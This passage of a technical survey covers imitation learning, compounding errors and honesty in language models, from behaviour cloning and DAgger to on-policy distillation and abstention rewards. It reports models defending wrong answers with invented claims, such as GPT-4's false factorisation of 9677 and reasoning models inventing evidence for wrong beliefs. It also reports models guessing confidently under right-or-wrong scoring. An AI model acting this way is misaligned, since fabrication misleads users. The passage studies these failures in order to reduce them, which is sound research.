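Foster and colleagues tested cloning on tasks whose length they could vary, scaling the rewards so that a perfect run was worth about the same at every length. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, but it started from random weights. They tried horizons from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. The loss hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps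 because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

The results were less favourable on two other tasks. When a simulated car had to steer around obstacles, the loss rose slightly with length. In the fourth task, the closest to language, a small GPT-2-style transformer learned to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer learned from its output. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss clearly rose as the strings got longer.

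Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself. Longer strings require a more complicated expert, so $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert$ has to grow. Consistent with the theory, a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the expert's weights grew with length. The theory's independence from the horizon may therefore have little practical value for writing, where longer texts usually demand more of the writer. The experiments included no interactive learner, so they can't show how much querying the expert would have helped.

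### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The guarantee for cloning depends heavily on realizability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens without it. They measure how far a model's distribution over whole texts lies from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

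which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If no available model matches the expert, the most we can ask is that training should find one nearly as good as the best available:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*) \;+\; \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

Ideally $C$ would be a small constant, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for cloning with the log loss it can grow in proportion to $H$, even with unlimited data.

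The proof uses a choice between two models, illustrated here with round numbers. Suppose there are 100,000 prompts, each with a demonstrated answer of 100 tokens. Model A goes wrong only on 100 rare prompts, where it picks every token at random from two options. Model B handles those rare prompts perfectly, but on 7,000 other prompts it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
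|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 1,400 |
| Total log loss | $100\times100\times\ln 2\approx 6{,}931$ | $7{,}000\times\ln 1.25\approx 1{,}562$ |

SFT selects model B, which gives 14 times as many wrong answers. The log loss penalizes model A on all 100 tokens of every answer it can't predict, although a user would count each answer as wrong only once. This penalty grows with answer length. With 100-token answers, SFT would still select a model like B if it gave up to about 6,200 wrong answers. With 200-token answers, the limit would be about 12,400. More demonstrations wouldn't change the selection, because both models' losses grow at the same rate.

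Errors compound differently here than in the ditch example. Model B's problem arises during training, when some imperfection is unavoidable and the loss determines which one remains, rather than from failing to recover after an error.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the learner can keep $C$ constant without asking the expert, because the demonstrations already contain enough information. Their $\rho$-estimator does this by comparing the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole answers, while limiting how much any one answer can count, but it is impractical for large models. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better than a factor of $H$, even for a simple family of models.

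Interaction isn't guaranteed to solve the problem either. Any method that fits one step at a time can suffer a factor proportional to $H$, including forward training, the interactive method with a separate policy for each step. The example behind this result is delicate, since the best available model differs from the expert by only $2^{-H}$. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor.

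### Learning what the expert values

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more positive case for interaction. An expert's behaviour often includes arbitrary choices that don't affect the result, and a small model may use up its capacity trying to copy them. To perform as well as the expert, the learner only needs to know how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. This is the expert's value function, the $Q^{*}$ in the definition of recoverability.

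The learner never sees these values, only the expert's actions. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, works through the task one step at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to step $h$, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for an action in each of those states.
3. Among the value functions the learner can represent, find the one by which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
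4. Make the actions that this function rates highly more likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step $h+1$.

If the learner's set of value functions contains the true one, a learner that does as well as the expert according to every function in the set also does as well according to the true one. The number of questions OVI needs depends on the size of that set, not on how complicated the expert's policy is. However, OVI's bound grows with $H^5$, so its advantage is not a better dependence on length.

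Demonstrations alone are not enough in general. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, in which any learner without access to the expert needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. A related example shows why. The expert has two equally good opening moves and always plays the same one, but a learner guided only by values plays each half the time. It has no demonstrations to follow after the move the expert never plays, so it keeps losing a fixed amount however much data it gets. Asking the expert what to do after that move fixes this.

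Whether interaction with the expert helps depends on what the learner can represent. If it can represent the expert's policy, cloning and DAgger can both succeed. If it can represent only the value function, it generally needs to interact. If it can represent only the reward, interaction isn't enough in general, because the learner can know which outcomes are good without knowing which actions lead to them.

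Viano and colleagues compared the methods on four small control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Each learner got either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of expert labels on its own behaviour, and the researchers repeated every run with 50 random seeds. With 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while a simplified version of OVI still did well with 2 neurons per layer. A method that learned values from demonstrations alone generally got worse faster than OVI did.

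DAgger's decline suggests that training a learner on its own states is not always enough to repair imitation. DAgger used on-policy data, but it still trained the learner to copy the expert's every action, which the learner was too small to do. In these experiments, the learner needed both on-policy data and an easier target.

The argument changes somewhat for text because the effect of each token is known. Demonstrations can then in principle be enough for a learner that can represent only a check on the final answer. But the existing method, by Joshi and colleagues, has to search through every possible response, and their number grows exponentially with length. OVI would choose one token at a time, using an estimate of how likely each partial answer is to end in a correct one. Developers already train such estimators, called "process reward models". Viano and colleagues did not test OVI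 on a language model, and they leave open whether the gains would carry over.

### A demonstrator who knows more than the model

None of these theorems is about truthfulness, so applying them to honesty requires interpretation. Honesty most naturally falls under the misspecified case, because an annotator who looks up Kalai's birthday follows a policy that depends on a fact the model doesn't have. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two common sources of misspecification, experts with privileged information and weak models trained to copy strong ones, and both fit this example.

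The guarantee for cloning doesn't help even if the network is large enough to store the birthday. Some setting of its weights then matches the annotator, so the problem is realizable, but the set of policies becomes enormous. Suppose it contains one policy for every way of assigning birthdays to a million people, so that $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is about 5.9 million. With 100,000 demonstrations and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, Foster and colleagues' bound is about 470, although the loss can never exceed 1. Demonstrations about some people's birthdays don't help the model predict anyone else's.

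A harder problem is that all these results measure success by closeness to the expert, in actions or in outcomes. An annotator who knows the answer never writes "I don't know", so a model that honestly abstains counts as a poor imitator. Reducing the factor $C$ or replacing cloning with DAgger would bring the model closer to the annotator, but Gao's argument implies that on questions the model can't answer, the closest it can get is a well-distributed guess.

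Learning values instead of actions removes only part of the difficulty. The model would no longer have to copy an annotator's phrasing or the order in which an annotator lists facts. But if an answer's value depends on its truth, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can't represent the value function for that question, because valuing "3 July" correctly requires the same missing fact as giving the right answer. It can represent an average, such as how often its guesses about obscure people are right. That could be enough to make it abstain, as long as the feedback rates an admission of ignorance above a wrong guess.

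Another of Foster and colleagues' examples is closer to what an honest model needs. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only demonstrations may need arbitrarily many of them, because it has to master the pattern. DAgger can give up on the first step and learn the correction from a small, fixed number of episodes. Similarly, a model might never learn a million birthdays but could quickly learn to withdraw a date it had made up. The example is easier than the model's situation, though, because the second step undoes the error completely and the expert knows which correction the learner needs.

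### When checking is easier than answering

So far the learner has asked an expert what to do. In RL, it learns only how good its result was, which may sound like less information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RL nevertheless works so well. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences and then run RL against it, although they could train the policy directly on the same preferences. The reward model can't contain more information than those preferences, and text sampled from the policy adds no new human judgments. In theory, the extra stage should therefore do no better than direct training.

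Of the explanations considered for why RL can do better than direct training, the generation-verification gap had the most support. For many tasks, a rule that checks answers is much simpler than a policy that produces them. The rule for checking a finished sudoku fits in a sentence, but a method for solving one takes far longer to describe. A simple checker needs relatively little data to learn. RL then has to consider only the policies that do best under some simple checker, a much smaller set than all the policies the model could represent. Direct training has to search the larger set, so it needs more data to reach an equally good policy.

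In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy preference training beat offline training on the same preferences when the model wrote ordinary summaries. The advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which makes them hardly more difficult to write than to judge.

Viano and colleagues similarly prove that, from any set of policies containing an optimal expert, one can build a set of value functions that is no larger and is good enough for OVI to succeed. The reverse doesn't hold, since a small set of value functions may be compatible with a vast number of equally good experts. Measured by the size of these sets, learning to judge actions is never harder than learning to choose them, and it can be much easier.

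Whether honesty has such a gap between checking and generating depends on the question and on what information the checker has. Checking that a summary agrees with a supplied document is easier than writing the summary. But to check Kalai's birthday from memory, a reward model needs the same fact that the policy needs to state it. The birthday is like the two-word summary, so the gap argument is no reason to expect RL to help. A reward model that lacks the fact may guess instead, as Kang's did when statements were unfamiliar.

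A grader with a reference answer can easily check the birthday. An annotator could have used the same answer as an SFT target, so the grader has no extra information about the world. But the grader compares the reference with something the model wrote. Over many questions, the scores show which kinds of answers the model gets right and which it makes up, information that the annotators' demonstrations don't contain.

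## Errors that build on the model's own earlier text

Errors needn't compound as badly as the quadratic bound allows. But when the demonstrator knew something the imitator doesn't, the imitator may fail to recover from an error because it can treat its own earlier guess as evidence about the missing fact. This can happen even if it has fitted its training data perfectly.

### Taking a guess as evidence

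In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns to predict recordings of the expert, so when the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box held one in every recording. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

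The same thing can happen in text. Suppose a little-known painter was born in either Lyon or Nantes. Annotators look up the town and name the right one 90% of the time. The model gives the two towns equal probability and happens to write "Lyon". A user then objects. This user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

Let $\theta$ be the true town, $a$ the model's claim and $o$ the user's reply. If the model conditions on its claim, it treats the claim as it would an annotator's:

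$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

If it treats the claim as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, the middle factor disappears. The model chose the word without knowing the town, so the word carries no information about the town:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The table shows both calculations for three rounds in which the model repeats "Lyon" and the user objects again. The calculations assume that each annotator's slip and each objection is independent of the others.

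| Latest event | Probability of Lyon, conditioning | Probability of Lyon, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | 90% | 50% |
| First objection | 69% | 20% |
| Second claim | 95% | 20% |
| Second objection | 84% | 6% |
| Third claim | 98% | 6% |
| Third objection | 92% | 2% |

Each claim multiplies the conditioning model's odds on Lyon by 9, and each objection divides them by 4. After three objections, its odds on Lyon are higher than they were before anyone objected. The other model would have switched to Nantes, or at least stopped insisting on Lyon, after the first objection.

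More accurate annotators make this worse. If they had been right only 70% of the time, each claim would have multiplied the odds by about 2.3, and the objections would have outweighed the claims.

Ortega and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert played the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator treats its own choices as evidence of which machine is best, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any one of the others, by 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so even a losing play doubles them. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

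More demonstrations or a larger network wouldn't fix this, because the model has learned something true about annotators. Chat models have markers that show which turns are the assistant's, but in SFT data an annotator or a stronger model wrote those turns, so the model may learn from the markers only to trust whatever appears there.

### Why feedback on the model's own claims helps

Suppose the model names the town and an annotator who knows the answer writes the next sentence. Half the time the model has named the wrong town, and the annotator's sentence fits the other town. From many such examples, the model can learn that the town it named doesn't help predict what the annotator will write next.

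Ortega and colleagues turn this into a training procedure that they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a hidden fact and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model predict the expert's next action, and sample an action from that prediction.
3. Reveal what the expert would have done, and train the model to give that action more probability.
4. Put the model's own action into the history, not the expert's, and continue from there.

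The procedure closely resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. DAgger corrects for unfamiliar states, and it adds little if the learner can already predict the expert exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that when the expert acts on a fact hidden from the learner, a learner trained only on recordings stays biased no matter how expressive it is or how much data it has.

Recordings can't replace the live expert here. If the model outputs "Lyon" where the recorded annotator said "Nantes", the rest of the recording no longer follows. Switching to a recording that begins with "Lyon" doesn't help, since it is probably about a painter who really was born there. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem. They also warn that retraining a model on web text that contains its own output would confirm its delusions.

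This only partly repairs the honesty failure. The model no longer treats its guess as knowledge, but it still writes "Lyon" half the time because the expert's labels never include "I don't know".

### When later evidence can reveal the hidden fact

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, asked when an imitator can eventually match a better-informed expert. Their first test had five options, one of them correct, and gave a noisy signal after each choice. The off-policy learner sometimes matched the expert in the long run. In other settings it picked an option at random and repeated it through 2,000 steps of mostly negative signals, so it was right one time in five. Small changes in how noisy the expert or the signal was could switch it between these outcomes. An on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the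 signal carried any information.

As in the painter example, a less accurate expert made cloning more reliable. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that an expert who errs more often visits more of the situations that the learner will create.

They also prove a general version. Let $\epsilon_\infty$ be the rate at which an on-policy learner still departs from the expert after a very long episode. Its average loss per step is at most $\mu\,\epsilon_\infty$, where $\mu$ is recoverability. Early mistakes don't affect this bound, so a learner that starts out ignorant can eventually match the expert. For cloning, the bound adds up the errors made over the whole episode, and in some problems the actual loss is that large.

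Two simulated robots gave a more practical test. Each had to run at a target speed that the expert knew. One learner could observe only whether it was going too fast or too slow, and the other could not see its target until 200 steps into the episode. Giving the learner its last five observations and actions made cloning worse, even though this history should have helped it work out the target. This was apparently because the cloned policy learned to repeat its previous action. The added history did not cause a similar decline with DAgger.

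This assumes that the episode eventually reveals the fact. That may happen if the user corrects the model or the task includes a search tool, but not if the model is writing a biography from memory. Nothing the model writes about Kalai's birthday provides evidence of the actual date, so on-policy training could at most keep the model uncertain about it.

### Early measurements in language models

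A language model is trained on other people's text but generates by continuing its own, a mismatch researchers call "exposure bias". In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured it in the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, let it continue to as many as 512 tokens, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert.

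The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the text's length. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. Sampling from the model's probabilities reduced the excess to 39%, and sampling even more randomly reduced it to 25%. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, tracked the error per step almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997 on a log scale) but tracked the error on the model's own text poorly (0.40).

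These numbers measure disagreement with another model, not falsehood. In one example, about a ship trapped by the Union blockade at Savannah, the model's most likely continuation repeated one false sentence about the British and Americans breaking the blockade. The more random version had less exposure bias and read better, but it contained at least as many falsehoods, including an invented "Battle of Camp Amish" and a Fort Laramie in Mississippi. In 2019, He and colleagues had also found evidence against the whole idea, concluding that language models tend to recover from their own errors.

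In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers were true. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem, and were often wrong. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right.

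The models then defended the wrong answer with false claims. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as its factors, but in a separate conversation it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked separately about their own false supporting claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These are honesty failures in the sense used here, because the models had grounds to reject what they asserted.

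Ortega's argument fits this case well. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, so in human text a factorisation naturally follows that answer. A model that guessed the answer then has to invent a factorisation.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors, including all of those about senators and all but about 10% on primes. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the right one.

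### What later models do

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on long factual answers and checked their claims against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose steadily with size, to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Larger models make false claims at a lower rate, although Chakrabarti concludes that they are less reliable. After a true claim, the chance that the next was false fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The chance after a false claim, calculated by multiplying by the ratios, fell from about 80% to about 50%. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of false claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end, while the smallest model's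 rose from 63% to 72%. The larger model deteriorates more over an answer but is still far more truthful throughout. Compounding therefore accounts for a larger share of false claims as models grow, even though the overall rate falls.

False claims could also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that mixed true and false ones, which removes some of this effect but not all. In a second experiment, a stronger model scored the options for each next token as a model wrote. The procedure suppressed options on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. Some of that reduction may come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

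The models also appeared more certain after making a false claim. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across a model's repeated answers, was about 30% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. The lower entropy would be expected if the model generates later text as if its first false claim were true. A detector based on the model's own uncertainty will therefore miss many of the later errors.

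Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunity to notice a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested execution rather than truthfulness, giving models all the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible, but reasoning before each answer reduced the effect.

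Reasoning models still have this problem. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), they commonly misstate facts partway through a chain of thought even though they get the same facts right when asked in isolation, much as GPT-4 did in 2023. In *PHRBench* (2026), 18 models seldom identified and corrected a hallucinated premise, although larger models did so more often.

*TuringSpace* (2026) studied reasoning models working on interactive visual puzzles. The models switched from a wrong belief to the correct one in only 6.5% of attempts, nearly always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved and rarely through further reasoning alone. In about a fifth of the failed attempts, the models worked out the correct solution but usually went back to their first belief, often inventing evidence for it.

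A 2026 review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, calls for tests that count corrections as well as new errors, since a longer chain of thought gives more opportunities for both. Errors clearly compound in some settings, but nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to the false statements current models make.

### How on-policy distillation works

The evidence on whether training on a model's own text reduces compounding is less direct. The training comparisons below measure success at solving maths problems, writing working code or repairing software, not truthfulness.

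On-policy distillation comes closest to interactive imitation at the scale of a language model. One round goes as follows:

1. The student writes a complete answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for every token, the probability it would have given that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a score, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
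5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

In symbols, the score is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token 60% probability and the teacher gives it 6%, the score is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is about +0.4. Averaged over the student's answers, the total score is the negative of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, so the method pulls the student towards the teacher on text the student actually writes.

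Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues established the approach for language models in a 2024 paper on learning from self-generated mistakes. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking Machines both reported that the approach could train small models on maths with far less compute than reinforcement learning.

The teacher is a language model that predicts what should come next, and it doesn't check the student's text against a hidden fact. If the student gives "Lyon" as the birthplace, the teacher may treat that as evidence and give a high probability to a second sentence about a childhood in Lyon. A teacher that can correctly predict the birthplace will also give "I don't know" a low probability, so a student that abstains gets a negative score.

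### The teacher on a bad prefix

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a teacher model recovers from a student model's mistakes by having it finish answers the student had started. When the student's opening was short, the teacher was usually much more accurate than the student. As the opening got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's.

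In training, scoring only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as scoring all of it, while the student learned almost nothing when only the last 30% was scored. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from making fewer early mistakes rather than from learning to recover later, even though the expert's advice on what to do after a mistake is what gives interactive imitation its advantage in theory.

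Weighting later tokens less, in proportion to how far the student and teacher had already diverged, raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score on maths and coding from 55.3% to 57.1%.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias". They found that the teacher gives the student's tokens less probability than the student does, but this is weak evidence because any model on average gives its own samples more probability than a different model would. They also found that the teacher's predictions on student text moved further from its predictions on its own text as the answers got longer, which is more informative.

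Their remedy lets the student write until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, with a looser limit where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. The teacher then takes over from the point just before the answer deteriorated. Training on the resulting text improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. Liu's robotics method, in which the expert steps in only before a damaging action, works on a similar principle.

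Evidence also suggests that a student can get better at continuing its own text without training on it. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students only on teachers' answers. They separated the student's error on the teacher's text from the extra error when it continues its own. Training on a mixture of the teacher's full probabilities and the single token the teacher chose increased the first error but reduced the second by more.

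They explain this by distinguishing places where one wrong token ruins what follows, such as a plus sign in a derivation, from places where many words would work. In the first kind, training on the single chosen token discourages risky alternatives. Across seven teacher-student pairs, versions of this method beat on-policy distillation on reasoning and coding, at about a tenth of the training cost.

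So on-policy text isn't the only way to limit compounding errors. But applying this remedy to facts would be risky. A birthplace also has only one right answer, and if the student doesn't know it, training it to put more probability on a single town teaches it to guess more confidently.

### DAgger for language agents

An agent that repairs software takes many turns, and if it edits the wrong file early on, it may spend the rest of the task on a problem it created. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained student agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 real software problems, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher.

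As in the original DAgger, the student trains on the teacher's labels for every situation. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher's turns keep early attempts from collapsing, a problem in on-policy distillation when the student is weak. The method also needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

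| Share of problems solved | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 4B student, SWE-bench Verified | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8B student, SWE-bench Verified | 26.2% | 29.8% |
| 4B student, 100 held-out problems | 16% | 17% |
| 8B student, 100 held-out problems | 16% | 19% |

SFT on the teacher's successful attempts and GRPO both did worse than on-policy distillation on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. The GRPO agents trained on a selected subset of 293 problems, so their results aren't directly comparable. On the held-out problems, DAgger's lead was one problem for the smaller student and three for the larger.

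A variant in which the student always starts and the teacher always finishes beat SFT and GRPO, and roughly matched on-policy distillation. DAgger's further advantage may come from mixing student and teacher throughout, though the methods differ in several ways.

This is good evidence that labeling the situations a learner itself reaches helps in long tasks. But the setting suits DAgger unusually well, because teacher and student see the same files and test results, and the teacher has no information the student lacks. The test suite also doesn't distinguish an agent that admits it failed from one that falsely reports success, since both count as unsolved.

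### Fresh samples and fixed samples

DAgger's labels came from a stronger model. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of fresh text more cleanly by keeping the ordinary supervised loss and training only on the model's own answers. To shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they sampled eight answers to each question and trained on the correct ones under 3,500 tokens.

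One version sampled new answers from the current model at every step. The other worked in seven rounds, each time generating enough answers for 50 steps and then training on that fixed set. The first version's answers quickly became shorter, with no loss of accuracy on a standard maths test. The second version's answers shortened only modestly, and its accuracy fell substantially.

The fixed samples were never more than 50 steps old, so sampling from the current model matters even when the alternative is text from almost the same model. DeepSeek's earlier comparison of frozen and current samples supports this. But the fixed-sample experiment doesn't isolate the effect of compounding errors. Both versions discarded every answer that ended wrongly, so neither learned what to do after an error it had failed to fix. The experiment also measured maths accuracy and length, so it doesn't show whether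 fresh samples would make a model more truthful.

### Learning to correct one's own errors

Compounding errors would be a small problem if models reliably corrected their earlier mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models fail to do this because they can't recognise the error or for some other reason. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output, with everything else identical. The 14 open models, none trained to reason at length, often corrected the error when it came from the user but not when it was their own. The benchmark measured this blind spot at 64.5%.

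That is close to a direct test of Ortega's distinction, since only the apparent author changed. A simpler explanation for the result is that annotators rarely leave a mistake in an answer and then correct it, so SFT data contain few corrections in the assistant's voice. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could already correct these errors but needed a cue to do it.

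In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that on-policy RL taught models to correct their own answers to maths and coding problems better than SFT on recorded corrections, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed. The RL trained the model on its own pairs of attempts, with a bonus for improving on the first. SFT fell short because the recorded mistakes weren't the ones the trained model went on to make, and because the model often learned to repeat its first answer with hardly any changes.

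The first of those problems can be solved without RL. *Backtracking When It Strays* uses a supervised loss on text that keeps the student's own faulty steps, adds a phrase that marks a change of mind, and continues with the teacher's correction. Yang and Jia's retraction training also used the model's own mistakes, in that case false statements.

Correcting a fact is a different skill from correcting a calculation. A model can find the right answer to a sum by redoing it, but if it guessed that a town was Lyon, it can only guess again. A reward that counts only a correct final answer gives it no incentive to withdraw the claim instead of naming another town.

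## Rewarding truth, abstention and admission on the model's own answers

A model that can't tell whether a painter was born in Lyon or Nantes has a third option, which is to say "I don't know". RL will teach it to take that option only if the scores make it worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

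$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is better than abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0% for $\lambda = 0$, 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 75% for $\lambda = 3$. The table gives the average reward for answering three kinds of question.

| Question | Chance of being right | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday the model never learned | 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
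| The painter's town, one of two | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| A fact the model recalls fairly well | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With no penalty, the model should guess even the birthday. With a penalty of 3, it should decline to name the town but still state the fact it recalls fairly well.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the first column. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". However unsure the model is, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Giving that answer scores more than zero on average, so abstaining is never the best choice.

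The proof applies whoever wrote the text, so a model that trains only on its own answers, under right-or-wrong scoring, has the same incentive to guess as one that imitates annotators. In Kang's earlier PPO experiments, the models guessed whenever an abstention received the same penalty as an error.

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from training rewards to benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". This scoring can favor a model that makes more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made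 far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

They then tested a simple precaution on four leading models of 2025. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error lost a point, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

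They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. Under stated rules, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where it meant choosing the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Without the precaution, the models still answered too readily. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four then scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

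### What the model's own answers reveal

A reference answer gives the grader the painter's birthplace but doesn't show how reliably the model can recall it. The model's sampled answers provide that information. If half of them name the right town, the average score reflects a 50% chance of being right.

GRPO makes this comparison within a single group of answers. Take the earlier group of eight, with two right answers, and suppose that five of the others are wrong and one is "I don't know". The advantages are then:

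| Penalty for an error | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| $\lambda = 3$ | +1.46 | −0.76 | +0.90 |

The model was right in two of its seven attempts, or 29%. That is below the threshold for both penalties, so training makes abstention more likely. If five of the seven had been right, abstention would have become less likely at $\lambda = 1$ and slightly more likely at $\lambda = 3$, because 71% falls between the two thresholds.

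Nobody has to sort the questions into known and unknown beforehand. The signal also adjusts to what the model currently knows. If the model learns the painter's birthplace during training, answering starts to score higher than abstaining. Relabelled SFT data and DAgger's stored labels don't adjust in this way.

Sampling from the model also lets training act directly on the model's most likely mistake. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that describe images. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, training on a reference answer makes the supplied word more likely. But the paper shows that this step does not narrow the gap in probability between the model's most likely wrong word and any other correct word. When the model samples the wrong word itself, training can make that word less likely.

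The method samples several descriptions of a picture from the model, uses a classifier with access to the correct answer to find the false ones, and trains the model to prefer a clean description to a false one. It then repeats the process with the updated model. On a test of whether descriptions mention objects that aren't in the picture, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of false descriptions by 79.5%.

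### TruthRL

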